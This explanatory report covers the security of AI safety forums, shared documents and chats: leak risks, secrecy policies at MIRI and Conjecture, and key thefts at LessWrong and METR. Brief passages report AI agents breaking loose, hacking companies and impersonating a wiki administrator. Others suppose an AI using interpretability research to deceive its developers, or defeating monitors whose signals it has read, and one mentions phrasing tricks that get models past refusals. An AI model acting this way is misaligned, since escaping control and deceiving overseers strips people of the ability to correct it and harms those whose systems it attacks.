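# Operational security of the AI safety community's forums, shared documents and chats

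## What are these forums, documents and chats, and who runs them?

The AI safety community is a loose network of academics, nonprofit staff, independent researchers and AI company employees who work on keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many of them study alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. They do much of their thinking in writing, mostly on three public forums, in Google Docs, and in the chat tools Slack, Discord and Signal. Besides finished essays, these services hold unpublished ideas, discussions of job candidates and reports made in confidence. Operational security is the habits and settings a group uses to keep such information from people who should not have it. For example, a team might remove a colleague's access to its documents on the day that person leaves.

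### The forums

LessWrong began in 2009 as a site about human reasoning and has become one of the main public venues for detailed argument about AI risk. Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, runs it with a core staff of six or seven, who also look after a conference venue and build websites for other projects. In December 2025, Lightcone said it needed about $2 million in donations for 2026.

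The same team runs the Alignment Forum, a narrower site for technical research that anyone can read and approved members can post to. It opened under its present name on 29 October 2018, according to the EA Forum's wiki entry *AI Alignment Forum*, and replaced an older site called the Agent Foundations Forum. Lightcone Infrastructure says that in 2017 an outsider needed 200 hours or more to learn the field from public material, if it was possible at all, because so much depended on talking to a few core researchers. The team wanted those ideas written up publicly, and estimates that by 2020 a newcomer could get oriented with 20 to 30 hours of reading. Private discussion continued, much of it in shared documents.

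The Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) serves a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and counts AI risk among its main causes. The Centre for Effective Altruism, also a nonprofit, runs it through an Online Team. The forum had about 5 full-time equivalents working on it before the cuts of 2025 and a bit over 1.5 in 2026, according to *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026), a farewell post by the team's departing head. That includes less than one full-time engineer, according to Ollie Etherington's *EA Forum Update* (2026). Until recently the forum used the same code as LessWrong. Etherington's team is now replacing it page by page. The new pages already carry a little over 80% of traffic, and the rest should take another 12 to 18 months. A very small staff will therefore maintain two codebases until some time in 2027, although the new one has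 more automated tests and should be easier to fix.

### Documents and chats

Outside companies and one outside nonprofit run the other four services. The most important difference between them here is who holds the encryption keys. Google, Slack and Discord encrypt ordinary documents and text messages on the way to their servers but can also decrypt them, so the company can technically read the text, as could an intruder who got far enough into its systems. Signal uses end-to-end encryption, so if two researchers discuss a job candidate there, the messages pass through Signal's servers but can be read only on the researchers' devices.

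Private messages on the forums have no such protection. At LessWrong, core team members with database access could read drafts and messages without a colleague's sign-off. They say they open messages only with permission or after a complaint of spam or harassment, and do not read drafts that were never published. Moderators of the EA Forum cannot see other people's messages, but its engineers can. By default, that forum also emails each message to the recipient, which sends the text through an email delivery service and puts another copy in the recipient's inbox.

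| Service | Who runs it | Staff | Who can technically read private content |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, Alignment Forum | Lightcone Infrastructure (nonprofit) | Six or seven core staff, shared with other projects | Staff with database access |
| EA Forum | Centre for Effective Altruism (nonprofit) | A bit over 1.5 full-time equivalents | Engineers with database access; for messages, also anyone with access to the recipient's email |
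| Google Docs | Google | Well over 100,000 across the company | Google; administrators of an organisation's account; everyone with an invitation or a working link |
| Slack | Salesforce | Tens of thousands across the company | Slack; the workspace's owners, through exports that some plans allow |
| Discord | Discord Inc. | Several hundred | Discord; a server's administrators, for its channels |
| Signal | Signal Foundation (nonprofit) | Several dozen | The participants only |

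Small teams run nearly everything in this table, but in two different ways. LessWrong and the EA Forum are platforms that small teams both build and run. If their code has a flaw, users can only protect a secret by keeping it somewhere else, and the fix has to come from a handful of people with plenty of other work. In *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked* (April 2026), one of the site's administrators wrote that the team often favours speed over security, and asked users not to keep highly sensitive information in drafts or messages. A commenter recommended Signal for such conversations, as have EA Forum staff.

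Large companies build Google Docs and Slack, and the small teams that use them only configure them. Google has a security staff that no nonprofit could match, but that staff won't notice that a team's hiring file is open to anyone with the link, or that someone who has left the team can still read its plans. The team is responsible for those mistakes and can correct them in an afternoon.

The forums also depend on other companies' products. The EA Forum rented its servers from Amazon until 2026 and has since moved to the hosting company Render. Its database was due to follow within weeks of Etherington's *EA Forum Update*. The forum's engineers therefore have to configure the hosting service correctly as well as maintain their own code.

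### The path of a draft

Suppose a researcher writes a note about an idea for testing whether an AI model is deceiving its users. If the note is a plain file, it stays on the laptop, but if it's in a syncing app, the app's maker also stores a copy. When the note has grown to a page or two, the researcher pastes it into a Google Doc. Google then stores the text and its version history, including any paragraph the researcher later deletes.

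The author then invites a few readers, who comment in the margins, sometimes at length. They receive parts of that discussion in email notifications, and any of them can download the whole document unless the author has turned that option off. Industry leaders also share drafts this way. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, shared a draft of the company's post "Planning for AGI and beyond" with an outside reader, who later published their remarks as *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*.

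The author then moves the draft to the forum. LessWrong introduced a new editor in March 2026. According to *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, the editor saves posts to the server in real time while the author is online, much as Google Docs does. Lightcone therefore has a copy as soon as the author pastes the text in, before any decision to publish. The author can also let anyone with the draft's link comment on it or edit it. An AI assistant can use the same link, and the company that operates the assistant then normally receives the text too.

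Publishing a post creates more copies without removing the earlier ones. Public archives and mirror sites copy the post, and LessWrong's database keeps draft revisions of published posts, as well as comments that users have deleted. The original Google Doc also remains, with every argument the author left out of the post. Many drafts are never published, and for those the Google Doc is the last version. Nobody has much reason to go back and restrict access to it.

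### An improvised way of sharing

LessWrong has had shareable drafts for years, but people still habitually start in Google Docs. *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs*, a question to the site's users, began from the observation that AI safety drafts there often drew ten times as many comments as a typical Alignment Forum post, some of them from people who almost never wrote in public. A member of the LessWrong team answered that Google had the better tool, with comments attached to the exact line they concern, and that people wanted privacy. People who speak for an organisation or handle information hazards (true information whose spread could cause harm) cannot chat freely in public. More often, in this view, authors just wanted readers they trusted and the chance to be wrong in private.

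The person who had asked the question disagreed, and found commenting on private documents more nerve-racking because one foolish remark might mean no further invitations. This person had got into a couple of important unpublished drafts only by finding out about them accidentally and asking. So access depends a good deal on who happens to know whom, which is a poor way to choose readers and not an especially reliable way to keep the wrong people out.

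The material in these documents deserves some care. *Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research* discusses collecting researchers' writing as data for AI tools. It notes that many alignment researchers use Google Docs and argues that most of the crucial insights are likely to be in documents and communications, with less in code.

In September 2022 *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* proposed a better way to share research privately, on the grounds that passing Google Docs around an informal network is hard to scale up safely. In one of its hypothetical cases, an independent researcher discovers a training trick that may be useful for safety but would clearly help companies build more powerful models faster. The researcher ought to tell someone, but has no trusted contacts in the field and could do real damage by telling the wrong person.

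The proposed remedy was a central hub where anyone could easily submit material but only approved people could read it. Permissions could not simply rank people by how much they were trusted, because an employee of one company should not see a competitor's secrets, however trustworthy that employee is. Confidentiality would need to be legally enforceable as well as technically protected, or large organisations would not take part.

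In a follow-up comment, the proposer reported the replies of about a dozen people in the field. They thought the hub might be useful if it took off, but it didn't solve a problem any of them had, and none of them was keen to do the work of reading across the access boundaries and putting people in touch. The proposer also came to expect that staff of large organisations would submit only what they were willing to publish anyway. Another commenter objected that asking individuals about their own needs was the wrong test, because the problem belongs to the field as a whole, and suggested a simpler shared workspace like those ordinary labs use internally. The objection to the survey is fair, but it leaves open who would do the work, and no such workspace seems to have opened to the field since.

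*An alignment journal coming soon* (2026) describes a philanthropically funded journal, still in incubation, that would give work ready for publication a more formal route. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute is among its advisers. A journal is little help, though, to someone who needs private readers for an idea that perhaps should never be published. LessWrong's new editor has many of the conveniences of Google Docs, but each author decides who gets the link. As of late 2026, authors still appear to invite readers mainly through personal contacts, and each small group chooses its own tools and settings.

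### Basic security terms

A threat actor is a person, group or system that might try to get, alter or destroy information. Someone with a grudge against a forum user is one example. A threat model describes what a group is protecting, from whom, and how far that adversary would go. The 2022 proposal included a rough threat model. It set aside the possibility that somebody would kidnap a person with read access, because a rival could much more easily hire a senior researcher for a lot of money. People may disagree with that judgment, but writing it down lets everyone see which precautions the group has decided not to take.

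A credential is anything that proves identity to a system, such as a password or the access key an engineer uses to reach a forum's database. Phishing is the use of a message made to look genuine to trick the recipient into giving up a login or opening a harmful file. A typical case would be a fake invitation to a shared document that leads to an imitation of Google's login page. Two-factor authentication requires a second proof besides the password, such as a one-time code from a phone, so a stolen password is not enough by itself. A passkey gives stronger protection because it is a login secret, stored on a device, that works only with the genuine site. A session is the period after login in which a service keeps a browser logged in without requiring the password again. Someone who takes an unlocked laptop with Slack open can use its session without the password or the code.

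The aims of security are usually divided into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality fails when an outsider reads a hiring discussion, integrity fails when somebody changes a researcher's post without the researcher's knowledge, and availability fails when people cannot get at a document they need. Availability can fail without an attacker. In December 2025, Lightcone Infrastructure wrote that it expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million, in which case LessWrong's archive would have needed a new host. The public posts would very probably survive even a disaster, because archives and volunteers hold many copies of them. Private drafts and messages have fewer copies, and adding a backup improves their availability but puts their confidentiality at more risk, because a thief then has one more place to find them.

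## What could a leak expose, and whom would it harm?

*Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked*, an April 2026 warning by a LessWrong administrator, lists 21 kinds of private data that a breach could expose. The administrator expected to have forgotten some. The 21 kinds fall into five groups by the harm they could do, and email addresses belong to two of the groups.

| Possible harm | Data on LessWrong's list |
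|---|---|
| Break-ins elsewhere, fraud, phishing | Email addresses; hashed passwords; details that Google, GitHub or Facebook pass on at login; payment details such as a PayPal address |
| Loss of confidences | Messages; draft posts and comments; draft revisions of published posts; deleted comments; conversations with the site's two built-in AI chat features |
| Exposure of interests and opinions | Votes; posts read, bookmarked or hidden; topic filters; notifications; pages visited and some clicks |
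| Linking a pseudonym to a person | Email addresses; former display names; location; browser type and the page a visitor came from |
| Embarrassment | Moderation history; actions in the site's past Petrov Day events |

The administrator thought a thief would most likely run software over the whole database to find passwords, cryptocurrency keys and access keys for paid AI models, and ignore everything else. LessWrong stores passwords only as hashes, scrambled versions that can't easily be reversed. A thief can still guess passwords and check each guess against the hash, so a short password may be guessed quickly. This kind of harm can at least be fixed. Someone who pasted an access key into a draft can replace the key, and the stolen copy stops working.

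Hardly anything else on the list can be replaced like that. A researcher who criticizes an employer under a pseudonym permanently loses that anonymity once somebody connects the account to an email address containing their surname. Leaked votes would expose people who marked down the posts of colleagues and possible employers because the site doesn't show who cast a vote. A week of somebody's reading history can also reveal what they are about to write. A leak of the AI chats may be worse, since people ask software things they wouldn't ask a colleague.

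People disagree about how long the damage lasts. The administrator estimated that well under half of breaches lead to data circulating publicly in any meaningful way, and pointed out that large files often disappear because storing them is expensive. The essayist Gwern replied in the comments that leaks are irreversible, and that many LessWrong users have moved into important positions since writing their old messages. Both can be right, because a paragraph copied from a file of several terabytes will probably survive even though the file itself may well vanish.

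The forum's list describes only one database. Across all the services the community uses, the harm from a leak depends more on the kind of material leaked than on where it was kept.

### Unpublished research

A stolen draft mostly hurts its author. Somebody else may publish the idea first or quote a claim the author had already dropped. Half-formed comments in the margins may also circulate, which can hurt the people who wrote them. For most drafts the harm is small, because the author was going to publish anyway and, on learning of the leak, can post the draft that day and claim the credit. AI research also moves so fast that an ordinary result is probably public or out of date within a year.

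A few drafts, if leaked, could hurt people who have never heard of the author. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) gives examples of these information hazards. Conjecture, a London alignment company, presumed it dangerous to leak code or a technique that trains AI systems faster, or a theory that leads to such a technique. It even wanted to hide its interest in published speed-up methods, because the interest might draw attention to them. Such a leak can't be undone, and it stops mattering only when someone else makes the same discovery. Conjecture also admitted that some of these leaks would do little harm and others a great deal, and that it is usually unclear beforehand which is which.

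Tests are another exception. A researcher might write 300 questions to find out whether a model deceives its users. If the questions get into a model's training data, a good score is no longer strong evidence that the model is honest. The researcher can write new questions, but that takes some months.

### Hiring discussions and references

A leaked hiring file could expose applications, interview notes, scores on test tasks and references. It could harm people who had little say in where the group kept it. A candidate may work at an AI company and not have told anyone there that they are looking for another job. A referee may have written frankly about a former colleague's temper on the understanding that only three people would read it. AI safety is a small field, so the candidate, the referee and the panel will probably meet again, perhaps when one is deciding on another's grant.

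The group can apologise for the leak but can't undo it. The candidate now knows what the referee thinks, and the candidate's next employer may too. Future referees will hear about it and write bland references, which will give later panels less information.

Some of the information in the file soon stops mattering, such as the news that someone applied for a job, once they have moved to another one. A remark about a person's health or honesty can affect their whole career, and is more useful to an enemy if the person becomes prominent. A commenter on LessWrong's warning suggested that a constant flood of leaks would make people care less about each one. Gwern replied that people would keep caring because leaks remain a useful weapon. Public indifference seems especially unlikely to protect a candidate whose references leak, because the few people who might offer them their next job may still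 pay attention.

### Disclosures

A disclosure is a report made in confidence, such as a whistleblower's account, a complaint about a colleague or notice of a dangerous finding. A whistleblower whose report leaks may lose a job or face a lawsuit, and removing the name from the report often isn't enough protection. If the report describes a meeting that six people attended, the employer can narrow the search to those six.

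A leaked complaint can expose the person who made it to retaliation. It can also harm the person accused, who may be innocent, by spreading the allegation through the field before anyone has investigated it. If a researcher has reported a way to get weapons instructions out of a model, a leak of that report puts the public at risk until the developer fixes the problem. After that, the report is fairly harmless.

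Identities stay sensitive much longer. Even after the facts of a whistleblower's case are public, the whistleblower's name needs protection for as long as somebody could retaliate. Once the name leaks, nobody can make it secret again. The group that received the report can help the whistleblower with legal costs or finding a new job, but other people with something to report will have seen what happened and may keep quiet.

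### Material received from AI companies

Evaluators are outside organisations, such as METR, that test AI companies' models. They may receive access to unreleased models, internal reports or release plans. A leak of this material harms the company first, but the evaluator may also lose its access, which would harm everyone who relies on independent testing. The person responsible also risks dismissal. OpenAI dismissed two researchers in 2024 over alleged leaks.

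LessWrong's administrator intended the advice in the post about wider threats for individuals without access to highly sensitive corporate secrets, and conceded in a footnote that this excluded many likely readers, including staff of AI companies and of the evaluators that receive information from them.

A company can repair part of the damage by moving a release date or fixing a weakness, though it may take years to trust the evaluator again. Much of the leaked material also loses its value quickly. A release date is worthless on the day of the release, and test results for an unreleased model lose most of their value once customers can try the model themselves. Details of a training method may stay valuable for longer.

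Such results now also matter to investors during the weeks when they are fresh. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 (Zvi, 2026, *AI #195*). An early test result could move a listed company's share price, and someone who trades on it, or passes it to a friend who does, may be breaking securities law.

Reading company secrets can harm a researcher, even if they have permission. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, a 2022 proposal for a private research hub, warned that companies might regard anyone with access to such material as legally "tainted". Presumably they would worry that a rival could accuse them of using its secrets. A leak could put researchers who never asked to see the material in the same position.

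### Altered and destroyed records

An intruder who can read a record may also be able to change it, which can be harder to notice than a leak. A candidate could lose a job because somebody removed the word "not" from a reference, and never find out why. A changed figure in an evaluator's results might lead a company to release a model it should have held back. One commenter on LessWrong's warning thought an intruder could profit from posing as an AI researcher who uses the site, as well as from reading researchers' drafts. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes a similar case on a small site in 2026, when OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and made some of their edits under a name that looked identical to an administrator's.

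After a genuine leak, forgers can make fake messages believable without having access to the records. Gwern noted that many of the "Epstein emails" most widely shared on social media were fakes, and that people believed them only because real emails had leaked. If LessWrong's messages leaked, anyone could invent a cruel sentence and attribute it to a well-known researcher. The researcher could disprove it only by publishing the real conversation, which the other person in it might not want.

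Destroying messages does the most damage to disclosures. A researcher who loses a draft has to rewrite it, but a complaint may rest entirely on a handful of dated messages and may go nowhere without them. Lost messages may also be hard to restore. In April 2026, a member of the LessWrong team said, when asked, that they did not think the site had any air-gapped backups of private content, which are copies kept off every network so that an intruder cannot reach them. People who need old messages as evidence therefore have some reason to object when others want the site to delete those messages.

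### The case for keeping alignment research secret

The community has argued about secrecy for years, but almost entirely about secrecy in research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest nonprofits working on alignment, took the strictest position. Its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) that most of its results would stay inside the organisation unless somebody explicitly decided to release them. AI researchers at the time routinely put their papers online for free, and Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called the policy the most extreme reaction yet to worries about misuse.

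Soares mainly argued that nobody can tell in advance where a basic insight will lead. MIRI was looking for concepts that would make alignment less confusing, and hoped that some would resemble interval arithmetic, which gives every number an upper and a lower bound so that the user knows how large the error can be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but not faster, and an alignment idea of that kind would be safe to publish. But others might resemble probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself but was central to developing software that can. Since MIRI couldn't tell which kind it had, Soares favoured delaying publication, potentially for a long time.

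The policy also had a psychological reason. Researchers at MIRI reported that they shied away from ideas whose dangers they had not yet thought through, and that they could think more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing they said would be shared outside. The policy let them tell colleagues about an idea first and worry about its dangers only when someone wanted to publish it. Soares thought outsiders would lose little, since hardly anyone was using MIRI's half-finished theories.

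MIRI expected substantial drawbacks. It would find it harder to recruit and judge researchers, get less feedback, help outside researchers less, and have trouble showing donors what they were paying for. Soares expected MIRI to face most of these drawbacks in full and still work faster overall.

Conjecture addressed the same concern by classing every project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project, while a private one could be shared with particular groups, such as another organisation's staff. The chief executive, as coordinator, knew about every project. Anyone could ask to start a project as secret, and the coordinator needed a good reason to refuse. A private project could become public only if all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agreed. Conjecture counted LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum as public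 outlets, and told staff to discuss secret and private projects aloud rather than in writing where possible.

The lists were short because of how probabilities multiply. If each person keeps the company's secrets with probability *p*, and people act independently, the probability that 30 people all keep them is *p* to the power of 30. This is 74% if *p* is 99%, 21% if it is 95%, and 4% if it is 90%. Colleagues aren't independent, since they share habits and software, but it still seems clear that a secret gets much less safe as more people learn it.

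A commenter on *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* also worried that a future AI would learn from everything on the internet, including discussions of the tools researchers use to inspect a model's internal workings. If the AI's goals conflicted with its developers', it could use this knowledge to deceive them. The proposal's author agreed that keeping such material out of easily collected training data would take little effort and was worth doing, but would not give up much convenience for it. Stricter secrecy would help only against an AI that was clever enough to get the research by trickery or hacking and then misuse it, but was not already lethal without it.

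That range looked narrow in 2022, and it looks wider now. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents at OpenAI broke loose in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. So AI systems can now act skillfully against their developers' wishes but are still far from able to defeat humanity. Whether reading about safety plans would help such systems depends on the plan. A mathematical proof still holds after an AI has read it, but a list of the exact signs that a monitoring program looks for may become useless. Security engineers have long preferred systems that stay safe when everyone knows the design and only a key is secret. Alignment researchers could often do something similar by publishing how a test works and withholding its questions.

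### The case against, and what became of the two policies

The simplest objection is that alignment research is meant to be published. It does no good until the people building AI systems use it, and MIRI agreed that its findings would eventually have to be released. Despite its caution, Conjecture estimated that 99% of ideas are not solutions and are valuable only because other people can think about them.

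Sceptics add that theft has rarely mattered much in machine learning. Researchers get most of their ideas from published papers, and stolen trade secrets do not seem to have been an important source of advances. This argument was more persuasive when the leading companies published most of their methods. They now hold more back, so there is more to steal from them, but that doesn't mean a thief would find anything comparable in an alignment nonprofit's drafts.

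Secrecy also slows criticism, because fewer people can find mistakes. *Thoughts on the weapon of openness*, an essay mainly about governments, argues that the damage builds up unnoticed. A secret project has some early successes, which persuade people to keep it secret for longer. The organisation then gets worse at its work, but its failures are also secret, so it keeps its good reputation and its funding. This argument implies that organisations should use secrecy rarely and briefly.

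MIRI's experience gives the critics some support. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the secret research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", partly because it was going too slowly. Most of MIRI's other research was also undisclosed by default, though it published some, including two new mathematical frameworks for reasoning about agents. According to *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, the organisation turned to policy and public communication in 2023 and expected to give research a lower priority. By September 2026 it was seeking publicity, with its leaders giving away 1,000 copies of their bestselling book to mark its first anniversary.

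It is unclear whether secrecy caused the project to fail, since ambitious research often fails in the open too and nobody did the same work in public for comparison. A MIRI employee commenting on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* said that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had resulted in essentially nothing, but still thought it had been the right bet. The gain in speed that Soares had predicted did not save the project, and at least some of the predicted drawbacks occurred. In the same discussion, a commenter complained that MIRI's secrecy made it hard for the public to judge whether to donate. The employee replied that MIRI mainly wanted the freedom to try odd things without justifying each one, and that people overestimated how much it withheld out of caution.

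*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, a discussion from October 2023, gives more detail on how the rules worked for a small team. The team had worked with Soares for about a year, and feared that his way of thinking would spread from them to other alignment researchers and then to OpenAI, where it would speed up the development of more powerful AI. Kwa, a member of the team, concluded that they had lacked the evidence for this and should have shared more. Asked to justify the fear, Kwa gave a 15% chance that the way of thinking was useful. If it was, Kwa thought it had a 15% chance of spreading if the team was careful and 50% if they talked to lots of people. These very rough numbers made the whole scenario perhaps 2.5% to 7.5% likely, though Kwa would have said 7% to 22.5% at an earlier stage.

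Another participant had heard that MIRI's confidentiality norms were fairly paralysing for some people. Soares explained that team members owed confidentiality to their team leader and that leader's judgement, not to him, but conceded that perhaps not all of them had been told this. This failure is probably common, and people who aren't sure what a confidentiality rule covers tend to assume it covers everything.

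Conjecture published its policy partly so that organisations with similar rules could speak more freely to one another. It later reported that many had praised the policy but none had publicly committed to a similar one. Employees signed nondisclosure agreements and faced dismissal for a deliberate leak, but the leaders could change the policy at any time.

### Why the argument doesn't carry over

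Critics of secrecy have the better case when it comes to ordinary research drafts. A leak usually does the group little harm, and keeping every draft secret shuts out readers who would have found mistakes. The exceptions are drafts that describe methods for training AI faster, or that reveal tests or monitoring details that stop working once a model has seen them.

Referees don't write for publication, and a leaked reference can expose a candidate's private life. That harms the candidate whether or not stolen secrets have ever advanced machine learning. Confidentiality does have a drawback, because candidates can't correct a false reference they never see. But the panel can ask the candidate about the claim without anyone else reading the reference.

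Whistleblowers often want the public to learn what they know, but that is no reason to expose their identities. If secretive organisations hide their own decline, as the essay on openness argues, confidential reports are one of the few ways anyone can find out, and people will make them only if they trust the recipient to protect their names.

Company material is the hardest case, because outsiders can't criticise an AI company properly without facts about its models, and some of what evaluators see probably ought to be public. But a leak is a poor way to publish it, because it releases everything in the folder, and the evaluator may lose access the next time there is something important to find. An evaluator that believes the public should know can press the company for permission to publish, or refuse the next contract unless it allows publication.

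MIRI's policy covered research results. Conjecture's covered only information that could speed up the development of powerful AI, and expressly excluded information that was merely damaging to reputations. It aimed mainly to prevent accidental leaks and left espionage to later policies. Neither policy therefore helps a small nonprofit protect a folder of references or a complaint received by email.

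## How secure have LessWrong and its sister forums been?

LessWrong's team has never promised much security. Since 2021 it has told users that a capable attacker could probably get into the database, and in 2024 it reported that somebody had misused one of the site's access keys. The team had no specific reason to think that the attacker had read private messages, but could not rule it out. The team's 2021 statements also covered the Alignment Forum. A suspected leak at the EA Forum proved to be a false alarm.

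### The team's answers in 2021

On 4 October 2021 the researcher Quintin Pope asked on LessWrong how good the security of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum was. Pope knew of no noticeable attack on either site but worried that this could change. Pope also asked whether Lightcone planned to add two-factor authentication and whether it employed outside security experts or penetration testers, who try to break into a system so that its owner can fix the weaknesses they find.

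A member of the team answered no to both. They thought the software's basic design was pretty good, but no outsider had ever audited it, and an expert who searched thoroughly would probably find a vulnerability. The site offered private messages so that readers could contact pseudonymous authors, and the team did not consider the feature a serious alternative to email.

A colleague estimated that a sophisticated attacker willing to spend 50 to 100 hours could probably gain access to most of the database. The colleague thought a government could probably get messages, votes and drafts too, if necessary through a user's or administrator's computer, and recommended Signal for conversations that had to stay private from such attackers. The colleague also thought it unlikely that the team would ever publish the whole database by accident.

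The colleague also used this estimate to decide how much effort security deserved, reasoning that further work would have limited benefit because the team was unlikely to keep out the best attackers, and that the site held little private information anyway. The point about the best attackers is right for governments, but most attackers are much less capable. Cancelling old access keys can stop an ordinary thief, even though it would barely slow down an intelligence agency. The theft that LessWrong reported three years later involved an old access key that had not been cancelled.

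The answers about keeping the site available were more reassuring. The team backed up the database with Amazon every night, and one member downloaded a copy to a hard drive every few months. Amazon had stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, which led the team to consider what it would do in the same position. It concluded that LessWrong could move to another hosting company without much difficulty, and one member guessed the move would take less than three days.

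The plan for dealing with automated accounts is outdated. Staff reviewed each new user's first post or comment and generally turned away anyone who wrote no better than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, even if they were human. Current models write far better than GPT-3, so good prose is no longer much evidence of a human author. One of the two team members admitted to having no good answer for when nobody could tell a bot from a person, and wanted to avoid checking passports, though that might work. The team also watched for groups of new accounts that suddenly began voting a lot, a check that works however well the accounts write.

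Other bots only copy the site. A LessWrong developer has described a continuous onslaught of crawlers, programs that download page after page, and thought LessWrong got more of them than other sites because its archive is so old. The team has revised its limits and firewall rules several times. When too many crawlers get through, the database can still fail, and staff receive an alert.

### The misused Amazon key

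In *All of RobertM's Comments + Replies*, RobertM reported that an attacker had found an old access key to LessWrong's Amazon account and used it to run Anthropic's Claude models. RobertM, a software engineer at Lightcone, had been a LessWrong developer and administrator since July 2022 and later wrote the site's April 2026 security warning. The report dates from about late September 2024, because it comes shortly before RobertM's remarks on Mira Murati's departure from OpenAI, announced on September 25.

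As far as the team could tell, the attacker used the key only to run AI models, which produced millions of tokens (the word fragments AI companies bill by), charged to LessWrong's account. But the team did not know how the key had leaked. According to RobertM, most of the ways an attacker could have found it would also have exposed the database credentials, presumably because the team kept both in the same places. Anyone with those credentials might have been able to read the site's private messages. The team replaced the relevant credentials and took steps to make another leak less likely.

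RobertM gave two reasons for thinking that the attacker had not looked at user data. First, the attack looked like part of a large campaign, and the people who run such campaigns automate nearly everything and seldom spend time searching one victim's files. Second, the database contained other keys for AI models that even a quick manual search would have found, and the attacker did not seem to have used them.

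The unused keys are the better evidence, because this attacker evidently wanted keys. If there was initially a 30% chance that the attacker had copied the database, and a 20% chance that an attacker who had copied it would leave the other keys unused, then learning that nobody used them lowers the 30% to about 8%. The starting figures are invented, and the result would be higher for someone who thinks an attacker would easily overlook the keys.

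The team's logs make a large campaign seem less likely. Some of the attacker's requests failed because they contained errors, then succeeded after a delay. A team member concluded that the operation was still under development and not yet running at scale. This suggests that a person was adjusting it by hand. A person would have had more opportunity than an automated program to read the database, but would also have been more likely to notice and use the other keys in it.

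Neither reason rules out a second thief. If the credentials leaked somewhere that several people could see them, one person could have taken the Amazon key while another, with no interest in running Claude, quietly copied the messages. The team had no evidence that this happened. The attacker who ran up the bill probably did not read anyone's messages, but this is less certain for others who could have found the credentials.

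### Why anyone would steal a key like this

Users were puzzled at first, since access to language models was cheap and getting cheaper. Krebs on Security (2024) offered an explanation on 3 October, reporting that criminals were using other people's cloud accounts to run sexual chat services, some of which involved child abuse. The operators charged subscribers, while the account holders paid for the models. The operators also used phrasing tricks to get the models to write things they would normally refuse.

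The security company Permiso had investigated several victims and found that none had switched on full logging. By default, Amazon's records did not include users' prompts or the models' responses. So Permiso published its own key as bait, with logging on. Somebody took it within minutes and made more than 75,000 successful requests in two days, nearly all sexual. The experiment cost about $3,500. Amazon sent several warnings, but the limits it placed on the exposed key did not at first stop anyone from using the models. Amazon tightened those limits around the time the story came out.

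LessWrong's attacker may have been in the same business, but nobody can check because the team had no record of the requests or the answers. The technical traces in the team's logs did not match the ones Permiso had published, though a commenter noted that many separate groups were probably doing this. The same commenter was alarmed that a victim without logs could be blamed for illegal material that someone else had generated. Full logging would have shown what the attacker was generating. It might also have prevented the theft, because Permiso found that some thieves check whether an account has logging turned on and avoid it if so.

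### A similar theft at METR

Eighteen months later, the evaluator METR had a key stolen in much the same way, and it had more money to investigate. METR (2026) traced the theft to March of that year. A researcher without access to sensitive material had been running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app written largely by AI. Visitors were supposed to log in through Google, but a flaw in the app silently disabled the login check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. The attacker found the server, took METR's key for publicly available models and used the key for three weeks.

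The stolen usage would have cost about $600,000 if the model's developer had not been providing it for free. METR missed the theft partly because free access meant it received no bill and could not set a spending limit on the key. Its staff were also used to seeing strange errors in large experiments.

Once they understood what was happening, they cut off the researcher's access, replaced every credential on the server and told the AI company involved. METR examined the evidence itself and had an outside firm, Calif, assess it separately. Both concluded that the damage was limited to the one key. METR then began reviewing the security of apps that researchers put online, added spending alerts where it could and expanded its logging. After a second incident in May, it paid for further test attacks, and it has since hired a head of security.

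METR could therefore base its reassurance on an examination of the server by two separate parties. When LessWrong's team made its announcement, it hadn't found out how its key had leaked and had to reason from the attacker's likely habits. The difference in effort is understandable, because METR has AI companies' secrets to protect, while LessWrong tells people not to give it any. But users still send each other secrets on LessWrong.

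### Staff access to private messages

A user lost trust in LessWrong's privacy because of something a friend had described, which started a debate about the site's own staff. In theory, every core team member has the database credentials to open users' messages, but the team replied that its members had very rarely done so. One could not remember ever doing it, and another remembered doing it once. Staff look at votes when they suspect manipulation, such as someone systematically downvoting one person's posts.

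Drafts are a little more exposed. Moderators can see a post that its author published and then withdrew, because other people may already have read or archived it. A developer investigating an automatic error report may also land on a page where someone is editing a draft. One team member said that when this happened, they checked the technical settings and tried not to read the text.

A user asked whether the site kept a log of who had looked up what in the database, and whether staff were unable to alter it. The site had no such log. A team member thought one might be technically possible even for a group of about seven, but that it would take extra work and do little to reduce the chance of snooping.

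Misuse would be hard to spot in a log because the people who hold the credentials are almost exactly the people who write the site's software. To test a change, they run a modified copy of LessWrong on their own computers, usually connected to a copy of the database but occasionally to the real one. The software then automatically sends the database large numbers of requests. A log would consist mostly of this traffic, so if someone had read an ex-partner's messages, that request would be hard to pick out. The team member would have found it more reassuring if every such request needed a second person's approval, but thought this would make daily work extremely slow, even after a large investment in new tools.

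That is a reasonable argument about staff, but a log can also help detect intruders. If the team had kept one in 2024, it could have checked for signs that someone had used the leaked database credentials, such as requests from an unfamiliar address at an odd hour, instead of inferring from unused keys that nothing had happened.

The user then suggested two promises that would require no new software. Lightcone would not read private messages unless someone in the conversation agreed, for example by reporting spam, and everyone with access would tell their colleagues whenever they opened private content.

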